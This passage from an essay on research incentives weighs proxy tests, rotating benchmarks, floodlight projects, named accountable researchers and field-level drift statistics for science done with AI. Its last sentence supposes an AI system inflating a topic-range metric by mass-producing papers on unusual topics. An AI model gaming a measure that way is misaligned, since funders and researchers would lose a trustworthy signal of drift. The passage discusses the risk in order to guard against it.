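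Another remedy is to turn vague questions into checkable ones. Wei notes that preparation can make checking much easier, as when someone writes an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program. But the new question may replace the old one. A researcher could check the bison diet quickly by measuring people's weight after a month, but a diet that causes rapid weight loss and poor health could pass that test. It would be sensible to publish what the new test leaves out and keep some funding for studying it.

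Changing the metrics regularly makes it harder to tune work to any one of them. Using several benchmarks at once, as Chen and colleagues did, has a similar benefit. But if none of the metrics measures hidden aims, researchers will still get no reward for studying those aims. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare results from year to year.

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", projects such as the Human Genome Project that map a whole area instead of only its promising parts. They also favour delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is very valuable. The delay might encourage exploration, but in alignment it could keep a useful warning from other developers.

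*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* would make a named researcher answerable for each question pursued. That researcher would have to be able to give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject an AI system's suggestions. This would take little effort, but a busy researcher could approve whatever the system ranks first. Nee and colleagues propose tracking each field's range of topics, share of new questions and share of null results every year. These figures could reveal drift early if funders do not turn them into targets. An AI system could easily inflate the range of topics by writing a thousand papers on a thousand unusual ones.
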